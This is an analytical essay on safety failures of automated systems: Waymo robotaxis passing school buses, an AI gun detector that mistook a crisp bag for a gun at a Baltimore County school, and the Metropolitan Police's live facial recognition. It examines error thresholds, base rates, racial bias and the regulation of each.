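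NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency will investigate whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. In both accounts, the car was passing a row of vehicles that could hide a child.

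I think the car should have been going slower. Its software had just made a drop-off at the school, which was good reason to expect children, and slowing from 17 to 10 mph for 100 metres would have added about nine seconds. Cars can't crawl past every parked vehicle in a city, but drop-off time lasts less than an hour and affects only a few streets.

### How much does the overall record count?

Waymo usually answers criticism with its crash statistics. When it announced the school bus recall, it claimed to have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). This fits a peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025). They compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same areas and found 92% fewer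 crashes that injured a pedestrian.

Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study has limits. Waymo employees wrote it. Many crashes by human drivers go unreported to the police, so the researchers had to estimate their number. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so software that beats it may still be worse than a careful driver. And the study covers too few miles to compare death rates. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.7 deaths over that distance.

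Crash statistics also leave out the school bus violations, because none of the known ones ended in a collision. That is only weak evidence that the violations carry little risk. Even if one illegal pass in ten hit a child, there would still be an 8% chance of 24 passes without a collision (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08). The real risk is surely much lower, but the absence of collisions in Austin is too little evidence to establish how low.

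The overall safety record is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road. More pedestrians might be hurt if people replaced their Waymo rides with trips in ordinary cars, and the Austin district's demand covered more than eight hours of every school day. But the record does little to justify tolerating a defect that the company can fix separately, because software that rarely hits people at junctions can still endanger a child getting off a bus.

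Waymo also had an option between continuing unchanged and suspending service. It could have programmed its cars to treat every school bus stopped during school hours as active until the bus moved off, even if a remote agent said otherwise. Passengers would occasionally have waited a few minutes behind an empty bus, but the rule would have protected the children while the company worked out why the violations continued, and kept most of the safety benefit that Waymo claims.

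### Regulation after the fact

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards covers how well a car's software drives. NHTSA can investigate a vehicle already on the road and require a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. States set traffic law, which is why the Austin citations came from a school district.

Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, but the agency recognised in its December letter that this requirement does not cover some illegal passes. NHTSA opened the first investigation because of a media report, and much of the later evidence came from cameras that Austin's school district had installed to catch human drivers. Officials in a city without such cameras might have noticed far fewer illegal passes.

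Judging by the penalties, NHTSA's strongest immediate power is to make Waymo answer its questions. The agency warned the company that failing to do so could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At the end of October, Waymo owed $2,100 in outstanding fines for passing Austin's school buses.

Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 2 December, two weeks after the last affected car had received the new software, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. Software updates make it possible to fix cars before a recall, which can be good because a traditional recall may take months to reach every owner. The recall did put the cause on the public record and gave NHTSA a promised remedy to check a year later. In June 2026, Waymo had to recall 3,871 vehicles for a different fault, described in NHTSA's *Software May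 Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

The NTSB investigates in more depth, but slowly. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report on Austin to take 12 to 24 months and thought the December recall had not fully solved the problem.

Lawsuits can also put pressure on a company. Austin's school district said it was considering all its legal options, but someone who sues for damages normally has to show harm, and nobody had been hurt. When someone has been hurt, damages can be much larger than any traffic fine. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

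The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives, would require developers to do some of the work earlier by preparing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system is safe enough for its intended use. The bill would also let a manufacturer exempt as many as 90,000 vehicles a year from existing safety standards, up from 2,500, and restrict states' power to set their own performance rules for automated cars.

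The safety case is the more promising part, but it would have helped with the school buses only if Waymo had to revise it for each software release. Waymo says its cars did not show this behaviour before the August 2025 update. A safety case written that spring could have described the priority-vehicle features accurately, but it would have been out of date by September, when most of the fleet had received the new software.

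## The false gun alert at Kenwood High School

Unlike Waymo's cars, which carry out their own decisions, a surveillance camera affects people only through whoever receives its alerts. On 20 October 2025, software connected to the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged something in a student's hand as a possible gun. Officials looked at the image and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Police still arrived 17 minutes later, pointed guns at four teenagers and found a bag of Doritos.

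### From a video frame to a police car

The software, Omnilert Gun Detect, comes from the Virginia company Omnilert. Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) reported that the county's school board had approved a $2.66 million contract running to May 2027. The district connected the software to its 7,000 cameras, making this the country's largest deployment of AI gun detection, according to Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023). By spring 2024, the software covered every school.

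The software searches video frames for people and the objects around them, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips for*. If an object looks enough like a gun, the software flags it and a person checks the image. Customers can do this first check themselves, but Baltimore County left it to Omnilert. On the evening of the alert, Omnilert's reviewers thought the object closely resembled a gun and forwarded the image within seconds, along with a short video and the camera's location.

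The district then does its own check. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its school safety department either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it. If they cancel it, nobody is supposed to take further action. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

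The district had set up the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert approved an alert, so people who could send armed officers received it before the district's reviewers had reached a decision. The software, a company reviewer and a district reviewer are all supposed to check an image before police respond.

### The evening of 20 October

Taki Allen, who was 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home from football practice. The district's timeline gives every time below except the dispatch, which comes from a lawsuit the four students later filed:

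| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police official who works with the schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers |
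| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

At least six police cars came, and officers ordered the four teenagers to their knees and handcuffed them. According to the lawsuit, the officers searched all four, while CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for* reports that they searched one. Allen later said he had wondered whether he was about to die.

Police later released body-camera footage. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert that falsely identified* reports that officers huddled over the image after the search and that several concluded it looked more like a bag than a weapon. The police department said its officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time".

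That information was a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The software had found a possible gun and Omnilert's reviewers had agreed that it looked like one, but three officials had then decided that it wasn't. The report no longer included any of this doubt by the time it had passed from the principal to the resource officer to the precinct. The students' lawyers claim that the responding officers had the image and failed to look at it before drawing their guns. If so, the officers might have prevented the confrontation by taking a few seconds to check a phone.

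### The bag or the hand?

Omnilert's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution for School* (2025) reports that Allen told a television station he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out". But he said the picture police showed him looked like a bag of chips.

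Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office's investigators attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not to a blue potato chip bag. They wrote that his hand was near his hip or pocket and held an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

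These accounts may differ less than they seem to. The item was presumably the bag, and a crumpled bag looks more like a pistol when someone holds it like one. But what a school can do about such alerts depends on whether the object or the way it was held caused them. Students can follow the district's advice to families not to bring objects that look like weapons to school, but it isn't reasonable to ask teenagers to monitor how they hold their hands whenever they take out a snack.

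### What the Inspector General found

The office published its findings in November 2025. It counted 9,500 cameras in the system, more than the district's figure, and found that the Kenwood alert had gone to five people from the school system and ten from the police. The principal had missed the cancellation after opening the alert from a text message, following the link to the video and pausing it to enlarge the image. Investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal told them that she noticed it only after trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that officers had cleared the school grounds.

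The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it gave investigators no attendance logs, so they could not verify this. The investigators also found that the district had provided no individual training.

The office recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all its administrators and its police partners in November.

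The number of recipients is probably the most important of these points. Suppose each of the 12 people who were not reviewing the alert had a 1-in-10,000 chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If that is right, and every alert goes to 12 people who are not reviewing it, the expected number of needless calls is 12 × 12 / 10,000 = 0.0144 a day, or about one every ten weeks. Sending alerts only to the three reviewers would remove this risk.

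It would also remove a safeguard, because reviewers can wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal might recognise the student or know that he has made threats. The district now tells administrators with concerns to contact a senior safety official. This keeps the safeguard and, if the official answers, puts the principal in touch with someone who knows about the cancellation. A simpler fix would be to replace the image behind the link with the cancellation, so that anyone who opened the link would learn that reviewers had rejected the image. Training can help, but a principal who thinks she is looking at a gun may not remember a meeting from two years earlier.

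### Was the alert biased?

All four teenagers are Black, and some of the complaints to the Inspector General alleged that the software targets students of colour. The office found no bias. It explained that the software focuses on a moving object and does not use race or gender.

This explanation makes it unlikely that the software uses race deliberately, but a detector given no information about race can still make errors more often for some racial groups than for others. If its training images contained few dark-skinned hands, for example, it might more often fail to distinguish a dark hand from the object it holds. Testing for this would require comparing false-alert rates for students with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same light.

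Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part. He has asked whether the principal would have alerted the police if the boys had been white. No one can answer that by testing the software, because the principal made that decision.

### A 90% score and a 99% false-alert rate

The students allege in their complaint that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four*. Yet the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts had required contacting the police. Both figures can be correct because guns are so rare in schools.

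Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 images of guns and 1,000 images of harmless objects, and then a district installs it in its schools, where it examines 20 guns and 20,000 harmless objects. In both settings it gives a score of about 90% to 45% of the guns and 5% of the harmless objects. The numbers are invented:

| | Developer's test | School cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Guns examined | 1,000 | 20 |
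| Harmless objects examined | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Guns with a score of about 90% | 450 | 9 |
| Harmless objects with a score of about 90% | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share of these scores that belong to guns | 450 / 500 = 90% | 9 / 1,009 = 0.9% |

The software works equally well in both columns, but harmless objects outnumber guns by a thousand to one in the schools, so an alert with the same score is much less likely to be a real gun there. A principal who sees "90%" on her phone cannot know this unless someone has told her how often such alerts are real.

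The lawyer's figure of 12 false alerts a day, spread over 9,500 cameras, works out to only about one false alert per camera every two years. A salesperson could honestly call such a camera very reliable, but the staff who review alerts from the whole county would still deal with a dozen mistakes a day.

The Inspector General's figure is the share of alerts that required police, which may differ from the share that were correct. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit treats more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. But an alert about a school police officer's own holstered pistol would be a correct detection that needs no police response. The true rate of false alerts may therefore be somewhat below 99%, though officers' pistols seem unlikely to account for most of the alerts.

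### One threshold for a reviewer, another for armed police

Under the threshold rule, software that is wrong so often can still be useful, because the harm of a false alert depends on how people respond to it. Having three people look at a picture for two minutes does very little harm, and twelve such reviews a day would take 72 minutes of staff time in total. If missing a gun is even 10,000 times as bad as one unnecessary review, the threshold is about 0.01%, so a review is worthwhile when the probability of a gun is 1% or far less.

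Sending armed officers is dangerous because a frightened teenager who runs or reaches into his pocket may be shot. If 1% of alerts are real and the only alternative is to do nothing, sending officers to every alert makes sense only if a missed gun is at least 99 times as bad as a needless armed stop. Some people would accept that ratio, since a school shooting can kill many children and most armed stops end without a shot. But if a two-minute review is available, sending officers immediately would mean 99 needless armed stops for every real gun, in return for reaching that gun two minutes sooner.

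The district had finished its review by 7:17 p.m. Suppose that its reviewers cancel 95% of false alerts and 5% of real ones. If the odds of a gun were 1 to 99 before the review, a cancellation lowers them to 1 × 5 to 99 × 95, or 1 to 1,881. An armed response would then be justified only if missing a gun were almost 1,900 times as bad as a needless armed stop. The principal didn't know she was acting on odds like these, and no one has shown that the officers knew.

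A low threshold can also make reviewers less attentive. At 12 alerts a day, if fewer than 1% need police, reviewers would see a serious one less than once a week. Like the safety drivers in Tempe, they could come to expect that nothing is wrong. The Kenwood review was quick and correct, but reviewers who cancel almost every alert would usually be correct even if they had stopped looking carefully. A district could check whether reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally inserting test images of real guns into the alerts.

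### Did the system work?

Omnilert and the district both said that the system had worked. Superintendent Myriam Rogers argued that the program had done its job by raising an alert for people to check. In November 2026, Omnilert apologised for what the students had gone through but defended alerting trained people to anything that might be a firearm, because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It added that district staff had cancelled the alert within about two minutes, that everyone who had received it was told, and that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

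This is right as an argument for a low threshold, but less convincing as an account of what went wrong, because Omnilert's own reviewers had approved the image. Mitchell maintained days later that it still looked like a gun to most people, but according to the complaint, the three officials recognised a bag of crisps. Omnilert's reviewers may reasonably approve doubtful images if they know that the district will check them again. But everyone on the recipient list can also infer from their approval that a person took the image for a gun, which makes a principal more likely to believe the alert.

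Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief who demanded a review of the system, told The Baltimore Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points". The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, likewise blames both a technology prone to false alerts and the adults who were supposed to protect the students. Even *When the chips are down*, an editorial in the trade publication Security Systems News that did not fault Omnilert's response, called the incident "one jumpy response away from a tragedy".

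The critics have the stronger argument. A gun detector is meant to bring armed officers to a place quickly, so neither the company that sells it nor the district that buys it can judge whether it works by looking only at the steps before the police arrive. The district's defence has some merit. After reviewing the incident with school and police officials, Jones said they had shown him cases in which Omnilert had captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes. But the public can't weigh those cases against Kenwood without knowing what they were.

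### The lawsuit

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal and several police officers. The students accuse them of unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest and negligence, among other things. They want damages and a court order to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

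According to the complaint, the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation. She allegedly took a screenshot of Allen holding the bag and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. After the search, the officer allegedly texted her that it had been a bag of chips, with a laughing emoji, and she replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking".

Engel says the principal overrode the cancellation. The district first said that she had not known about it and had followed protocol, and later clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security staff. The Inspector General's account supports the claim that she didn't know. She is much more to blame if she saw the cancellation and ignored it than if she missed it because she was zooming in on a picture. In the second case, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever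 designed the notifications and chose the recipients. The texts, if they are genuine, show a lack of concern for the students, but they were sent after the search and don't show what she knew at 7:17.

### The gun at Antioch High School

Omnilert's software had also failed to detect a real gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, where the software was installed. He killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded others and then killed himself. Omnilert said the gun was not visible to the camera and that no system relying on video could have detected it, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*.

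If that is true, a lower alert threshold would not have helped, because the software had no image of a gun to score. This would also weaken the case for tolerating false alerts. A school accepts them to catch more guns, but gains nothing when a gun stays in a bag or under a jacket until the shooting starts.

Antonyous Henin, a survivor, has sued Omnilert in what SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes as one of the first major legal challenges to AI gun detection in American schools. According to Ars Technica, he alleges that the company knew, or should have known, that camera placement, angle, distance and lighting could cause its system to fail in an emergency. Omnilert now faces one lawsuit over a gun its software missed and another over a false alert. Adjusting the threshold to reduce the risk of one kind of lawsuit would increase the risk of the other.

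### How accurate is gun detection?

There is little independent evidence for Omnilert's claim that its software can tell guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. In *Digital Dystopia*, the American Civil Liberties Union complained that companies selling surveillance technology to schools generally lack independent and unbiased evidence for their safety claims. The Kansas City Defender notes that Omnilert has a designation under the SAFETY Act, a federal law that limits a company's liability if its product fails during a terrorist attack. The designation involves a government review, but it does not provide an error rate for a school's own hallways.

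Staff discover false alerts because somebody checks the alerts, but they learn that the cameras missed a gun only if it turns up some other way. The district's records therefore can't show how many guns the cameras missed, and neither can the finding that fewer than 1% of alerts required police. Testers could measure this by carrying replica guns past the cameras in an empty building, at various distances and in daylight and darkness. They could carry phones, umbrellas and crumpled crisp bags along the same routes to measure false alerts under the same conditions.

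The Maryland General Assembly (2025) passed a law ordering a study of weapon detection, including AI software, in public middle and high schools. The Maryland Center for School Safety is carrying out the study over two years and plans to gather formal evaluations of effectiveness and bias, with a final report due by 1 December 2026. According to the center's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), the published reports will leave out information about individual schools and districts, which state law protects. Kenwood parents may therefore learn how well such systems perform in general, but not how well their school's system performs.

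## Live facial recognition by the Metropolitan Police in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to search crowds for people on a police watchlist. The force reported that in the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. No British statute deals specifically with the technology, and the European Union's restrictions on this kind of policing do not apply in Britain, so the police have made most of the rules themselves.

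### From a face to a street stop

Officers set up cameras on a van or on street furniture such as lampposts. Software finds each face in the video and turns it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It compares this template with those of the people on the watchlist and raises an alert if the similarity score is high enough. The law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* explains that an "engagement officer" then judges whether the match is viable before anyone approaches the person.

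When a face matches nobody, the system deletes the template immediately, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). It also blurs the person's image in the system, though a trained operator watches the live video. The deletion covers biometric data but not necessarily ordinary footage. British Transport Police, which has been running its own trial at London stations, keeps its ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days.

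The force has therefore chosen the threshold, the watchlist, the place and what happens to everybody else's data before the first person walks past. LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital* reports that police forces usually put together a watchlist for each deployment and discard it afterwards.

### How errors change with the threshold

The best public evidence about the threshold comes from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police were using. In July and August 2022, volunteers walked through the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of 178,000 strangers to count false matches, and added the volunteers'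 pictures to the watchlist to measure how often the software found them.

| Threshold | Share of walks on which the software found the volunteer | Estimated false alerts per face, watchlist of 10,000 | Black volunteers falsely matched | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | under 0.004% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 0.004% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 11 | 4 | 0 |
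| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 22 | 8 | 3 |

The last three columns show the number of people falsely matched against the full list of 178,000. Black volunteers made 29% of the walks, Asian volunteers 26% and white volunteers 45%. The laboratory raised the 85% in the third row to 89% by adjusting how the software detected faces, but this also produced a few more false matches.

Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras and 50 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. At a threshold of 0.60, the software would find about 43 of the 50 and raise 14 false alerts. At 0.56, it would find 47 and raise 65. Lowering the threshold would be worthwhile only if missing a wanted person were at least 11 times as bad as a false alert. If only five of the 100,000 were on the list, missing one would have to be about 113 times as bad, so the right threshold depends on where the police put the cameras.

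The extra false alerts would also disproportionately affect Black people. At a threshold of 0.56, two-thirds of the falsely matched volunteers were Black, an imbalance Mansfield found statistically significant. He found no significant imbalance at 0.60 or above and advised police to use thresholds in that range where possible.

This advice is sensible, but a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. Four of the six people falsely matched at 0.60 were Black, again two-thirds. For a watchlist resembling the Met's, Mansfield estimated one false alert per 4,300 Black men at that threshold, one per 4,700 Black women and one per 4,600 Asian men, but fewer than one per 10,000 for white people of either sex. With so few errors, the laboratory could not rule out chance. A higher threshold makes any bias harder to detect but reduces the number of people it affects.

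Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group that campaigns against the cameras, objected that the report confirmed race and sex biases but left the police to choose settings that mitigate them. The objection is partly fair, because the same software can pass or fail a fairness test depending on a numerical setting its operator controls. Misses were more evenly spread, with the software finding Black volunteers on 86% of their walks and white volunteers on 89%, a difference that could be due to chance. Crowding and age affected misses more, partly because taller people hide shorter ones from the camera.

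The laboratory has since tested a rival product on the same 2022 recordings. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at the two higher of three thresholds. Some older software for searching stored police photographs did far worse. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports false-match rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people in the system that searches the Police National Database.

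Every extra picture on the watchlist is another chance of a false match, and Mansfield assumes that false alerts rise in proportion to the list's size. Ben Russell, the Met officer who leads nationally on facial recognition, wants a national watchlist of serious offenders, so that cameras outside a London match against a Manchester team would also look for people wanted in Manchester. A few hundred extra names would make little difference. A list of 100,000 would produce about ten times as many false alerts as a list of 10,000 at the same threshold. To compensate, the police might have to raise the threshold, and the cameras would then miss more people on the list.

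### One in 300,000, or one in 100

The Met puts its false alert rate at 0.0003% of faces scanned, or about one in 300,000, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. This is far below the laboratory's estimate for a threshold of 0.60.

The rate of false alerts is much higher per alert than per face. If each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and the ten false ones made up at most about 1% of them. The rate per face is useful to a passer-by who wants to know how likely the cameras are to pick her out by mistake, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the rate per alert.

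Between February and July 2026, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial at busy railway stations and got a single alert, which was false (Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The trial therefore had a lower rate of false alerts per face than the Met, even though none of its alerts were correct. It cost more than £320,000 and did not lead directly to an arrest. The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how rare the target is, as with guns at Kenwood.

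Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten is a small sample, but a simple calculation casts doubt on the claim about significance. If false alerts fell evenly on everyone scanned, and a quarter of those people were Black, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people about once in 2,400 times. Even if half were Black, it would happen 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for significance. The Met's claim is hard to accept unless about half the people scanned were Black, or the force compared the false alerts with something other than the passing crowd.

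For example, it might have compared them with the people on its watchlists. A watchlist with many Black faces could produce more false matches for Black passers-by even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. That might explain the imbalance, but it would not make the result any fairer to the people stopped.

Officers caught some of the errors. They did not stop four of the ten people and spoke only briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. They arrested none of the ten.

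The Met had not published its next annual report by early November 2026. Police have since given totals of 4.2 million faces and more than 1,100 arrests for 2025. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports just over 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests for the same year, and the Metropolitan Police's own *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports more than three million faces and 12 false alerts. On any of these totals, police arrest roughly one person for every 3,000 to 4,000 faces scanned.

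### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson was walking near London Bridge after a shift with Street Fathers, a charity that tries to keep teenagers away from knife crime. The Met's cameras matched him to a picture of his brother. Officers told Thompson, who is Black, that he was a wanted man. When he asked what for, he recalls, they replied "that's what we're here to find out" (Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*).

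Officers asked Thompson for his identity documents, checked him for scars and tattoos and repeatedly demanded his fingerprints, according to Big Brother Watch. When he refused, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after 20 to 30 minutes. His brother was on bail for allegedly inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson himself (Information Rights and Wrongs' *JR of Met's Live Facial Recognition Policy dismissed*). The Met later paid Thompson a settlement.

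Brothers can look alike, so the software's error was understandable. A stricter threshold might not have prevented it, because a brother's face may score higher than a poor picture of the right man. The officers' review was a more serious failure. Thompson said he showed them bank cards and his passport, which are much better evidence of identity than a resemblance. The officers could reasonably have worried that these were false, since they were looking for a man suspected of a violent crime, but they could also have asked him whether he had a brother.

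The police treat the human decision as the main safeguard against this kind of mistake. Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, relies on it when he predicts that the technology will make people safer. The safeguard works only if officers are willing to believe that an alert is wrong, and an officer who sees 99 correct alerts for every false one gets little practice at doubting them. Training could help, but in November 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, reported that the Met was not refreshing its training on live facial recognition and kept no official record of how many people had completed it (Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*). The regulator still rated the force "reasonable" overall and made 11 recommendations about live use.

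### How much may the police leave to officers?

The European Convention on Human Rights requires a public authority that interferes with private life to act "in accordance with the law". British courts take this to mean that the rules must be clear enough for people to foresee roughly how the authority will use its power, and must include safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, went to court to challenge the use of live facial recognition by South Wales Police, whose cameras he believed had scanned him at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. He lost at first but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The court ruled that the force's policy gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had not done enough to guard against racial and gender bias.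 But it accepted that a police policy could provide an adequate legal basis, which disappointed campaigners who wanted an Act of Parliament.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the next major case, against the Met. Their action had already had some effect. The Met's commissioner accepted that parts of the old policy were not "clearly expressed", and in September 2024 the force adopted a new one. It removed broad watchlist categories that had covered victims, people at risk of harm and associates of other people on the list. The new policy allows the cameras only in three situations:

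- at hotspots for crime or missing people;
- to protect major events and critical national infrastructure;
- where specific intelligence indicates that a sought person is likely to be at a particular location.

Carlo and Thompson argued that the hotspot rule was so loose that the police could use live facial recognition across much of London. The policy let officers consider "operational experience" when identifying hotspots, which the claimants thought was too vague. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The judges read the phrase as the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, used alongside crime data, and not as one officer's hunch. They also relied on the approval that senior officers must give and on a written assessment of whether each deployment is proportionate.

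The judges treated the clarity of a power as more important than its breadth. Mondaq explains that a broad discretion can be lawful if people can tell its scope and the conditions for using it. On this reasoning, a policy that plainly allowed cameras in most of London could be lawful. Big Brother Watch claims that the present policy covers the vast majority of the city. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) describes hotspots as map hexagons that rank in the top 25% for crime. Because the cut-off is based on rank, some areas would remain eligible even if crime halved everywhere.

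The court refused to admit the claimants' expert reports on how much of London the policy covered, because they did not help answer the legal question. The claimants had chosen not to argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court decided only that the rules are clear enough, not whether the arrests justify scanning millions of people. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Ball that this narrow approach was defensible in public law but frustrating, because it left campaigners without an obvious place to raise their wider concerns.

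The court also left discrimination largely unexamined. The judges said a challenge backed by proper evidence might succeed if the policy had a discriminatory effect, but the claimants' lawyers had only "faintly asserted" the point, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. The ethnic breakdown of the false alerts would be an obvious starting point for such a challenge.

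Thompson said he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it. No outcome had become public by early November 2026.

### Finding wanted people by scanning everyone

The police have a substantial case for using live facial recognition. Of the people arrested in the year to September 2025, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the Met (Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*). Over a quarter of the 962 arrests concerned violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). In a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras, which led to 173 arrests, including that of a person who had been at large for more than 20 years.

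These people would have walked past an ordinary patrol unrecognised. Some might have been caught later by other means, but the arrest figures can't show how many. The Met also reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. Comparing one area before and after cannot separate the cameras' effect from everything else that changed.

Correct alerts don't always lead to arrests either. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or notification requirements. The matches for the other 79 may also have been correct, even though those stops didn't lead to arrests. Whether the stops were useful supervision or needless intrusion depends on what those people were legally allowed to do, which the software can't assess.

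Critics object most strongly to scanning people the police are not looking for. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch argues that the technology treats every passer-by "as a suspect by default", contrary to the presumption of innocence (Big Brother Watch's *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition*). Immediate deletion answers this objection well for most people, who lose a fraction of a second of anonymity and never learn of it, but less well for Thompson, who had to prove he was not the man the police wanted. It also depends on the police continuing to delete the data. A camera fixed to a lamppost could do much more than search for a short list of people if a future policy allowed it, and the High Court declined to consider such developments.

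People may also stay away from demonstrations if they expect the police to identify them there. The judges accepted that the cameras could affect protest, but gave weight to the requirement that the police consider this before each deployment. The force therefore makes the first assessment of whether its own cameras will deter people from protesting. In mid-May 2026, a few weeks after the ruling, the Met used live facial recognition while policing a far-right rally in central London. Campaigners had worried about this use, and their concern applies whatever the marchers' views, because the same policy covers every other march.

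### The plans of 4 November 2026

The government consulted the public on a new legal framework between December 2025 and February 2026, and on 4 November it announced that it would legislate. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises a statute with specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies, and a single independent oversight body to take over and expand the work of existing watchdogs. The framework is to form part of the Police Reform Bill, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

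Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice, and private users such as shops would get a separate one. In extreme cases, the new body could take enforcement action against a force, which might end in a court injunction. The technology would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. Police use would also have to be "intelligence led and proportionate". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) explains this as using the technology only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area".

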